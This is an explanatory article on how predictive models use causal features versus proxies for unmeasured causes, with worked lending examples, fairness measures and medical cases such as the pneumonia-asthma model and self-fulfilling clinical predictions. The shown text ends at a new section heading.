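# Causal features and proxies for unmeasured causes in predictive models: effects on accuracy and fairness

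## What separates a causal feature from a proxy for an unmeasured cause?

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will fall ill, or how many accidents a driver will have. Often the records omit the cause of the outcome, so the model relies on variables that are merely correlated with it. These variables are called proxies.

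A feature is causal if changing it would change the outcome. A proxy helps predict the outcome, even though changing it would have no effect on the outcome. Training a model for accuracy does not distinguish between the two, because both reduce error on past cases.

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan (Y). Repayment depends on the applicant's financial stability (U), meaning steady income, some savings and few sudden bills. The lender has no measure of stability, but the application form records a postcode (P), and stable households are more common in some postcodes than in others.

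### The lending example as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and chance. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each equation as an assignment with the sign :=, which runs in one direction only, from causes to effect. The lender's world needs three of them, here with made-up numbers that are easy to check:

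- U := 1 (stable) with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 (unstable).
- P := 1 (north) with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0, otherwise 0 (south).
- Y := 1 (repays) with probability 0.9 if U = 1 and 0.5 if U = 0, otherwise 0 (defaults).

The causal graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: P ← U → Y. No arrow joins P and Y, but they correlate because U is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of both. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and data on stork numbers and birth rates alone fit all three graphs equally well. Similarly, the lender can't tell from postcodes and repayments alone which way the arrows run.

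Out of 1,000 applicants, 500 are stable, and 400 of those live in the north. Of the 500 unstable applicants, 100 live in the north. In the north, 360 stable and 50 unstable applicants repay, or 410 out of 500. In the south, 90 stable and 200 unstable applicants repay, or 290 out of 500. If Y = 1 means the applicant repays and P = 1 means the postcode is in the north, then P(Y = 1 | P = 1) = 0.82 and P(Y = 1 | P = 0) = 0.58, so a lender who knows the postcode forecasts repayment better than one who doesn't.

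Now suppose a housing agency moves all 1,000 applicants to the north, an intervention written do(P = 1). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an intervention as replacing a variable's equation with a constant, as an outside experimenter would. This removes the arrow from U to P and leaves the other equations unchanged. The applicants are as stable as before, so 450 + 250 = 700 of them repay. Moving everyone to the south also gives 700, so P(Y = 1 | do(P = p)) is 0.70 for either postcode. The gap of 24 percentage points disappears because postcode is no longer evidence of stability once stability stops influencing where applicants live.

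Forcing a value on everyone is the extreme case of an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues also describe soft interventions, which change an equation without fixing its result. If rising rents pushed half of the stable households out of the north, the second equation would change even though nobody had set anyone's postcode, and the lender's 0.82 would be out of date.

A postcode can cause the model's score, Ŷ, without causing the outcome. A model trained on postcode alone scores northerners at 0.82 and southerners at 0.58, so moving north raises an applicant's score by 0.24 without making them more likely to repay. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that when a model has several inputs, even the score differs between seeing a postcode and setting it. Selecting applicants who live in the north also selects for whatever else northerners share, such as higher incomes,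 whereas setting the postcode breaks its link to those traits.

*Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for reading causal effects off an ordinary predictive model, even an opaque one: the features include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. Seeing a feature's value and setting it then lead to the same prediction. Recording U would satisfy the condition here. Stable applicants repay at a rate of 0.9 in both postcodes and unstable ones at 0.5 in both, so the postcode would no longer affect the forecast. The condition is much less demanding than the usual one, because other variables can stay unmeasured and the analyst doesn't need the full causal graph, but an unmeasured direct cause still violates it.

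A collider is a variable with two causes. Suppose loan officers used to interview applicants and approve anyone who was financially stable or had a referral from a branch manager, and that referrals had nothing to do with stability or repayment. Approval is then a collider (stability → approval ← referral). Among all applicants, a referral doesn't predict repayment. Among approved borrowers, those without a referral must all be stable, and they repay at 90%, while those with one are stable only half the time and repay at 70%. This happens because holding a collider fixed makes its causes correlate. A lender who trains a model only on past borrowers holds approval fixed without noticing, and the model gives applicants with referrals lower scores even though referrals have no effect on repayment.

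### How a non-causal feature comes to predict

The graph limits how a feature can carry information about an outcome. Under the rules that Li and colleagues set out, a path between two variables carries association if it contains no collider and the analyst has not held any variable on it fixed. A path without colliders can run from the feature to the outcome, which makes the feature causal. It can also run from the outcome to the feature, or through a common cause of both. Selection on a collider, as in the referral example, opens further paths.

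Most proxies for an unmeasured cause are related to the outcome because the cause affects both. The graph is P ← U → Y, where P is the proxy, U the unmeasured cause and Y the outcome. There are two kinds of these proxies. One is a noisy measurement, which is designed to record U but does so with error, such as a questionnaire about household budgets. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) gives the examples of laboratory measurements that stand in for a patient's hidden physiological state and survey responses that stand in for preferences. The quality of such a measurement can be summarized by its reliability, which is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from U. If P = U + error, where U has variance 4 and the independent error has variance 1, the reliability is 4/5.

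The other variety is a separate effect of the same cause, like the postcode. Postcodes weren't designed to measure financial stability, but they are related to it because households choose where to live partly based on their finances, along with jobs, schools and relatives. The lender's equations are the same for either variety of P, but the two can fail for different reasons. A rewritten question or a new laboratory machine can distort a measurement, while a shift in the housing market can break the link between postcode and financial stability.

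A symptom is an effect of the outcome, Y → P. For example, a disease affects a patient's medical history and test results, so a model that diagnoses the disease from those records predicts a cause from its effects. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, call such tasks anti-causal and hold that most machine learning tasks are of this type. *When Shift Happens* (2025) describes the opposite direction, from features to outcome, as the prevalent one in tabular data, such as the records lenders and hospitals keep. The two claims need not conflict, because the first covers machine learning in general and the second covers only tabular data. A lender forecasting next year's repayment cannot use symptoms of it, because the outcome has not happened yet, whereas a bank looking for past fraud may have little besides symptoms to use.

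Some features are both causes and proxies, and education level is a likely example. Stable households keep their children in school longer, and schooling may itself make borrowers a little better at managing a loan. Suppose education (E) has the same link to U as the postcode had, and also raises the chance of repayment by 4 points, from 0.48 to 0.52 for unstable applicants and from 0.88 to 0.92 for stable ones. The lender then sees a repayment rate of 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.84 among the more educated and 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.56 among the rest. If education were set by intervention, the rates would be 0.72 and 0.68. A model would therefore learn a 28-point difference, of which 4 points are causal and 24 arise because education is a proxy for U.

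How the 28 points split between cause and proxy depends on the assumed direction of causation between education and stability. If schooling produces stability, so that E → U → Y, all 28 points could be causal. Sorting features into causes and proxies therefore requires knowledge from outside the data set, and people can sort them incorrectly.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

Writers on machine learning use the word for at least three relations. A proposal to "remove the proxies" means something different under each.

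So far, "proxy" has meant a stand-in for an unmeasured cause. In work on discrimination, it more often means a stand-in for a protected attribute (A), a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or policy restricts unequal treatment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, such as the name on a résumé. A combination of features can also act as a proxy. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of web browsing, where a visit to one website reveals very little about a person's gender but a whole browsing history contains enough weak hints to predict it well. This is why deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, fails. Others define the term causally, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine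 learning* (2021) reserves it for variables downstream of the attribute.

Tschantz finds that this second sense mixes two ideas. "Zip code is a proxy for race" may mean that zip code can reveal race, or that a particular model uses it in place of race. How well zip code reveals race depends on the population, since a correlation can be strong in one city and absent from the surrounding state. Proxies can also be used openly. Where law or privacy prevents analysts from getting demographic data, they sometimes predict people's gender and use the predicted labels to check a model for bias. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reviews this practice under the name proxy fairness. A protected attribute can also be a proxy for an unmeasured cause, as when an insurer charges by sex because it cannot observe driving style.

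In the third sense, a proxy is a label, a recorded outcome that the model trains on in place of the one people care about, as when arrest stands in for offending. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists others: the cost of care for medical need, a supervisor's review for job performance, and loan default for creditworthiness. Defining a label can involve many choices. In the Federal Reserve figures that *Classification* examines, a "bad" borrower is anyone who, within a set period, was at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. A weak proxy for a cause makes the model less accurate, which the lender can see when testing it, but a poor label can go unnoticed because the test uses the same label. The lending example avoids this problem by assuming that the lender wants to know whether borrowers will repay.

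A single variable can be a proxy for both a cause and a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents but cannot observe aggressive driving. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. Car colour therefore helps predict aggressive driving but is also correlated with race, so pricing on colour overcharges careful drivers of that race.

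*An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) puts numbers on a variant with engine power in place of colour:

- engine := 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
- accidents := 20 × aggressiveness

Two equally aggressive drivers of different gender differ by 3 units of engine power, and a score based only on engine power counts those 3 units as a sign of aggressiveness. An insurer that also records gender can subtract them and calculate accidents as 2.5 × (engine power − 3 × gender), which equals 20 × aggressiveness. On the paper's measure of unfairness, the classifier that used only engine power scored 0.36, while the one that used both inputs was counterfactually fair, meaning its decisions would not change if the driver's gender were different. The correction works because engine power is a collider, a variable affected by both gender and aggressiveness, so among drivers with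 the same engine power, gender gives information about aggressiveness. It is valid only if the equations are right and gender has no separate effect on accidents.

The postcode in the lender's model fits the same pattern wherever segregated housing ties race to neighbourhood. Stability (U) and race (A) both affect postcode (P), so the graph is U → P ← A, with U still causing the outcome (Y). Deleting the postcode would discard information about both stability and race.

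### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers mainly use three measures to judge how a model's errors are distributed across groups. The lender approves every applicant whose score Ŷ is at least a threshold t.

- **Equal selection rates:** P(Ŷ ≥ t | A = a) is the same for every group a. Each group gets the same share of approvals.
- **Equal error rates:** P(Ŷ ≥ t | Y = 1, A = a) and P(Ŷ ≥ t | Y = 0, A = a) are each the same for every group. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so do applicants who would default.
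- **Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = s, A = a) = s for every score s and group a. Of the applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in each group.

*Classification* calls the first two independence and separation, and treats calibration within groups as essentially equivalent to a third criterion, sufficiency. The measures conflict when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group a would repay and 50 of 100 in group b, and the lender approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups.

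| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay / would default | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 |
| Approved repayers | 64 | 40 |
| Approved defaulters | 4 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 68% | 50% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 94% | 80% |

The two groups have equal error rates but different selection rates, and the repayment rate among approved applicants also differs. This last row follows from the formula for that rate, TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)), where TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and p is the share of repayers in the group. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups and neither is zero, a different p must give a different repayment rate among the approved. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the general conflict between equal error rates and calibration to earlier work by Chouldechova and by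 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The standard exceptions are when the groups have equal repayment rates or the predictor is perfect, though Benger and Ligett find a few others.

The best possible score for a given set of features is calibrated for any group that those features identify, so ordinary training tends to produce scores that are nearly calibrated for those groups. Benger and Ligett prove that full calibration within groups may be impossible when the features do not fully encode the protected attribute. A lender that removes race and every proxy for it may therefore lose calibration by race.

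The choice of fairness measure affects who gets a loan and who is harmed by lending mistakes. *Classification* applies different rules to Federal Reserve credit scores for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Under equal selection rates, the false positive rate, which is the share of borrowers approved among those who later fell seriously behind on payments, was more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers. A single threshold for everyone earned more than equal error rates, which earned more than equal selection rates. The analysis could only move thresholds on an existing score, so a lender able to retrain the score might lose less profit under either constraint.

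## What does a model learn from a proxy, and what happens when the proxy or the cause is changed?

The postcode in the lending example could only be north or south, but many proxies are quantities, such as a test score or a blood pressure reading. A linear model is the simplest way to see what a model learns from such a proxy.

Suppose the lender asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about their household budget. U is still the applicant's financial stability, which the lender cannot observe. P is now the questionnaire score and Y the amount the applicant repays. All three count from the average, so an average applicant has the value 0. The equations are:

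- U := chance variation, with variance 1
- P := U + m, where m is the questionnaire's error, with variance 1
- Y := U + n, where n is everything else that affects repayment, with variance 1

U, m and n are independent of one another, so the graph is P ← U → Y, as it was for the postcode.

### One proxy, worked in full

A linear model predicts Ŷ = b × P. Training sets the slope b to minimize the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Ŷ)² over past applicants. This slope is the covariance of P and Y divided by the variance of P. P and Y have only U in common, so their covariance is Var(U) = 1. The variance of P is Var(U) + Var(m) = 2, so b = 1/2.

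To get the error, substitute the equations into Y − Ŷ:

Y − 0.5P = (U + n) − 0.5(U + m) = 0.5U + n − 0.5m

The three terms are independent, so their variances add to 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. A lender with no features would predict the average for everyone, with an error of Var(Y) = 2. A lender who could observe U would predict Ŷ = U, with an error of Var(n) = 1. The error with the questionnaire, 1.5, is halfway between these two because the questionnaire's reliability is one half. With a reliability of r, the slope in this model would be r and the error 2 − r.

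One extra point of stability adds 1 to repayment, but one extra point on the questionnaire adds only 0.5 to the score. Statisticians call this attenuation, or regression dilution. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the slope on a noisy measurement is the true effect multiplied by the reliability, Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(m)). Noise in the outcome does not shrink the slope. If n had a variance of 5, the predictions would be much worse, but the slope would still be 0.5.

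The shrinkage is correct for forecasting. An applicant who scores 2 points above average was probably somewhat lucky with the questions, and the best linear guess at their stability is 1. A lender who treated the score as an exact measure of stability and set b = 1 would have the error Y − P = n − m, with a variance of 2, and would forecast no better than without the questionnaire.

The slope of 0.5 is wrong only if the lender uses it to estimate how much more people would repay if they became more stable. To estimate that, the lender has to divide the slope by the score's reliability, which gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. One way to find the reliability is to give the same applicants two questionnaires with independent errors and correlate the two scores, which gives 0.5 here.

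### Adding a measured cause

Real models have more than one feature. Let X be the applicant's income, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with stability. Suppose the two correlate because both depend on occupation. Income also directly helps people repay, so the outcome becomes Y := X + U + n, where the true effect of X is 1.

A model trained on income alone gives it a weight of 1.5. Each extra point of income comes with 0.5 points of extra stability on average, so the weight includes the effects of both. The surplus of 0.5 is omitted-variable bias, which equals the effect of stability (1) multiplied by the slope of stability on income (0.5).

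Suppose the model now uses the questionnaire score, P, as well as income. Income already explains a quarter of the variance of U (0.5 squared), which leaves 0.75 unexplained. The questionnaire's error has a variance of 1, so P gets a weight of 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 0.43. Questionnaire scores rise by 0.5 for each point of income, so including P reduces the extra weight that income had as a proxy for U by 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.21. Income's total weight is then about 1.29.

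| Features in the model | Weight on X | Weight on P (or U) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 1.50 | – | 1.75 |
| X and P, error variance 4 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 1.63 |
| X and P, error variance 1 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| X and P, error variance 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| X and U | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The questionnaire removes 43% of both the bias in the weight on income and the avoidable error. If a lender adds it as a proxy for stability and says the model "controls for" stability, more than half of the bias and avoidable error still remains.

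Dalal and colleagues prove that the remaining bias equals the effect of U on the outcome, times the error variance of the proxy, times the slope of X on P, divided by the variance of X that P leaves unexplained. Here that is 1 × 1 × 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.286, which matches the table. An analyst can calculate the slope and the unexplained variance from recorded data, without observing U.

The formula also shows that a proxy helps least when the unmeasured cause is strongly correlated with a feature the model already has. If income and stability correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, income alone would get a weight of 1.9, and adding the same questionnaire would only reduce it to 1.76. Income would already contain most of the information in the questionnaire, so the training data would provide little basis for separating the effects of income and stability.

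Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking in the United States, using national health surveys from 1971–74 and 2015–16 to predict who smokes from age, race, education and a poverty index. The C-statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.61 to about 0.70 for men and from 0.65 to about 0.70 for women. Smoking has become more closely tied to poverty. A study that uses the poverty index as a proxy for social disadvantage would therefore leave more bias in its estimate of smoking's effects today than it would have fifty years ago. This assumes that the index measures disadvantage about equally well in both periods and doesn't itself influence who smokes.

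Their other example, the Coleman Report, fits less well. This large American study of schools from the 1960s adjusted for proxies of family background and found that school resources explained little of pupils' achievement. Later experiments found that class size and teacher quality do matter. Dalal and colleagues suggest imperfect proxies as one possible reason for the conflict. But if better-off children go to better-funded schools, the remaining bias in the paper's formula is positive and would have made school resources look more effective than they are, so something else must have lowered the estimate.

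Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that adjusting for a noisy proxy of a hidden cause reduces bias under fairly mild conditions when the measured cause is a yes-or-no treatment. The hidden cause must affect the treatment in one consistent direction and the outcome in one consistent direction. The proxy's error must be unrelated to the treatment and the outcome once the hidden cause is fixed, and high readings must go with high values of the cause. The estimate that adjusts for the proxy then lies between the unadjusted estimate and the truth. The result applies to ages and incomes recorded in bands, and to the 2020 US Census data, to which the Census Bureau added random noise to protect privacy. Earlier researchers had found cases where a proxy that splits the cause into "high" and "low" fails to reduce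 bias. Zhang and Lee report that in all of them the hidden cause's effect changes direction somewhere along its range.

### Why a weight is not an effect

If an applicant's income rose by one point and nothing else changed, repayment would rise by 1. The applicant's score would rise by 1.5 in the income-only model and by 1.29 in the model with the questionnaire. One more point on the questionnaire would raise the score in the model with the questionnaire by 0.43, but repayment would not change.

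This depends on the assumed direction of causation. If income caused stability, the income-only weight of 1.5 would be the correct total effect of a pay rise.

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, add the model's score to the causal graph as an extra variable, with an arrow from every feature the model uses. An analyst can then follow the arrows from a changed feature to both the outcome and the score. Their example is a classifier that labels patients healthy or sick from a drug's dose, blood pressure and heart rate. The dose may itself raise heart rate and blood pressure, in which case changing it moves the score by a different amount than its weight suggests, and the patient may get worse. A large weight on the dose therefore doesn't show that changing the dose will make a sick patient healthy.

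Published medical models contain weights that would be dangerous to read as causal effects. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The medication is most likely a proxy for past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, and stopping it would not remove that history.

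A misreading of this sort nearly changed policy during the covid-19 pandemic. In a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so its estimate for respiratory disease probably included some of the harm from smoking. Its developers warned against a causal reading, but van Geloven and colleagues recount that policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking protects people, and that France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

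### Changing the proxy, the cause or the measurement

We return to the first model, whose only feature is the questionnaire, and keep the trained score Ŷ = 0.5P fixed while the world changes.

| Change | Average change in Y | Average change in Ŷ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise everyone's P by 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 1.75 |
| Raise everyone's U by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.75 |
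| Change the proxy's error variance to v | 0 | 0 | 1.25 + 0.25v |
| Set P independently of U, with variance V | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0.25V |

An easier questionnaire might raise everyone's P by 1, and a debt-relief programme might raise everyone's U by 1. The lender's scores go up by 0.5 in both cases. The easier questionnaire leaves repayment unchanged, so the scores become 0.5 too high, while the debt relief raises repayment by 1, so they become 0.5 too low. A lender with a fixed threshold will approve more applicants either way, though only the debt relief justifies this. The lender can't tell from the scores alone which change has happened.

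The fourth row covers a change in the quality of the measurement. The error is 0.5U + n − 0.5m, and only the last term changes, so the mean squared error becomes 0.25 + 1 + 0.25v. Once v exceeds 3, the lender would get more accurate predictions by ignoring the questionnaire and predicting the average for everyone than by using the old model. Retraining would prevent this. At v = 3, a retrained model would use a slope of 0.25 and have a mean squared error of 1.75, against 2 for the old one.

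A model that is not refitted gets little benefit from a better proxy. If the questionnaire became perfect (v = 0), the old slope would still be half what it should be, because it was fitted to noisy scores. The error would be 1.25, whereas refitting would reduce it to 1.

A mismatch can arise without any change in the instrument. Clinical trials sometimes average several blood pressure readings where a family doctor takes one. If one reading is as noisy as the questionnaire, an average of six has an error variance of 1/6, and a model trained on such averages uses a slope of 0.86. When this model is applied to single readings, its error is 1.76, compared with 1.5 for a model trained on single readings.

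The last row of the table shows the worst case, in which something sets P without regard to U. The proxy then carries no information about U, but the model still uses it. The prediction error is Y − 0.5P, and because P and Y are independent, its variance is 2 + 0.25V, which grows without limit as V increases. A clerical error that shuffled questionnaires among applicants would make P independent of U, and applicants coaching each other on the answers could do the same.

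Shuffling also leaves the variance of P at 2, and it doesn't change the average or any other statistic of the questionnaire scores taken by themselves. A lender who monitored only the inputs would see nothing wrong while the error rose from 1.5 to 2.5. To detect the increase, the lender would have to compare the predictions with actual repayments.

A model that used U itself would not have this problem. Whatever value U is set to, repayment changes with it, so the error of Ŷ = U stays at 1.

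*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) shows the same contrast in a simulation with a symptom in place of a proxy. One feature causes the outcome but predicts it only roughly. Another is an effect of the outcome and predicts it more closely, so ordinary feature selection picks it. An intervention then shifts both features, as when mice receive a drug, and predictions from the effect become badly biased, while those from the cause do not. More training data from before the intervention would not help, and predictions from the effect can be arbitrarily bad.

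### A changed measurement in real hospital records

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested a case close to the fourth row of the table. The models used the first 48 hours of records to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. One version used each patient's latest readings, a second added how the readings had changed over time, and a third added how often and when staff had taken them.

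The frequency of measurement can be a proxy for a danger that no single reading captures, because staff check a patient more often when they are worried. But the frequency also depends on local routine, which differs between hospitals and has nothing to do with the patient.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients at one institution and measured log loss, a penalty that is highest for confident wrong predictions. Among 21,682 later patients at the same institution, adding the timing and frequency of measurements lowered log loss by 0.0056. Among 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in a separate database, it raised log loss by 0.0011, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. With each hospital weighted equally, the increase was 0.0034 and the interval excluded zero. Adding changes in the readings lowered log loss by about 0.014 in both groups of patients.

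These differences are small, and the hospitals differed in more than their measurement routines. Two further experiments make measurement a more convincing explanation. In the first, Pike deleted readings at random, so that only the measurement changed, and the version with timing and frequency lost its advantage. Retraining on equally thinned records restored it, which is consistent with the algebra. In the second, Pike trained on the many hospitals and tested on the single institution. Timing and frequency helped there too, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that a model may need to be trained on a variety of measurement practices before it can use such information elsewhere.

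### Pneumonia and asthma

In a well-known case, also from hospital care, a model was right about the data but dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

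Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but the patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

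The researchers rejected the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk, for example, if those women had received extra care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could find the weight for asthma and change its sign.

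Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient had received intensive care, so the explanation relies on what the doctors knew about their hospitals, not on a test in this data set.

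The missing variable here is treatment. Asthma raises the risk of death from pneumonia, but it is also a proxy for intensive care, which lowers that risk. The weight on asthma, like the weight on income, is the sum of the two parts. The proxy part is larger, so the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die without intensive care, compared with 12% of other patients. Every patient with asthma gets intensive care, which lowers their death rate to 8%, and nobody else gets it. A model trained on these records accurately predicts a risk of 8% for patients with asthma and 12% for the others. If the hospital then uses these predictions to send home everyone with a risk below 10%, the patients with asthma go home without intensive care, and 20% of them die instead of 8%.

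Retraining on the new records temporarily makes the model correct again. The retrained model gives patients with asthma a risk of 20%, so the hospital puts them back in intensive care and their death rate falls to 8%. After the next retraining, the model gives them a lower risk, and the hospital sends them home again.

Researchers on the real project noticed the rule before using any such model on patients. Van Geloven and colleagues say they wrongly assumed that patients who were unlikely to die when treated in hospital would also have been unlikely to die at home. Such models estimate what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk under current care. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins against heart disease, has a similar weakness. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the ten-year follow-up, so some patients may have a low score because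 similar people were later treated.

Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the readable model by setting the asthma weight to zero or redrawing it as positive. Zero would still understate the risk for a patient who would be sent home, since the doctors consider asthma a danger. Deleting the feature and retraining could be worse. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing a feature from their models changes the weights on correlated features, so wheezing or chronic lung disease might take over part of asthma's misleading weight.

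### When predictions change treatment

The asthma model's failure would at least have been visible, because more patients would have died than it predicted. Recent medical work describes models that cause harm while appearing to perform as well as before, or better.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them because the side effects are hard to bear. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients the model rates most likely to survive, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

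Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow tumours: survive six months | Fast tumours: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (everyone gets radiotherapy) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After (only slow tumours get it) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has made the two groups more different. In their own simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the assumed treatment effects were not unusually strong.

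A drop in AUC can be good news for the same reason. If a hospital starts treating patients at high risk of a heart attack, successful treatment brings their risk closer to everyone else's, so the model has a smaller difference to detect.

A loss of calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was good. In the example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of patients survive. Calibration would have been just as poor if a better treatment had raised survival to 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it only if the treatment stays the same for every group, or changes only where it has no effect. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not helped anyone through better treatment. Their proofs cover only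 a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

Retraining can make a harmful policy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them die without ECMO, and the next version of the model lowers the estimate to 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't reveal it, because none of them receive the treatment. In the asthma example, predictions went back and forth because a high predicted risk brought more treatment, but here a poor forecast brings less treatment,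 so retraining reinforces the forecast.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, the staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the collapse doesn't happen. The warning then counts as a false alarm. Machine learning researchers study both kinds of feedback as performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, gives an example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

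The ECMO and radiotherapy cases are hypothetical, and neither paper documents a hospital where a model did this kind of harm. But the conditions for it are fairly common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models to predict how patients fare on ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, and the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should receive it.

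As a remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight, when training a model, to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Such patients are useful evidence, but doctors presumably had reasons for treating them, and any reasons missing from the records are another unmeasured cause.

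Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to test the decision itself. In a cluster randomized trial, some doctors or hospitals get the model and others don't, and researchers compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials provide the best evidence but note that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

The main alternative is prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's risk separately for each available treatment. For a pneumonia patient, it would estimate one risk for care at home and another for intensive care. This is fairly straightforward with data from a randomized trial. With ordinary hospital records, the analyst must adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looked. If the records contain only a proxy for that, the adjustment is incomplete, just as the questionnaire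 left income with a weight of 1.29 instead of 1.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to an article that concluded that models without a causal basis may be useless or even harmful in medicine. They call that conclusion overstated. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate how likely an outcome is for a given patient, and that it can do that well even if its features aren't causes. The linear model supports their view as long as nothing changes, since the questionnaire cuts the error from 2 to 1.5 without causing anything. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept ordinary prediction models for purposes such as planning care or offering psychological support, where the forecast isn't used to choose a treatment that affects the risk.

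## What happens when people change their features to get a better score?

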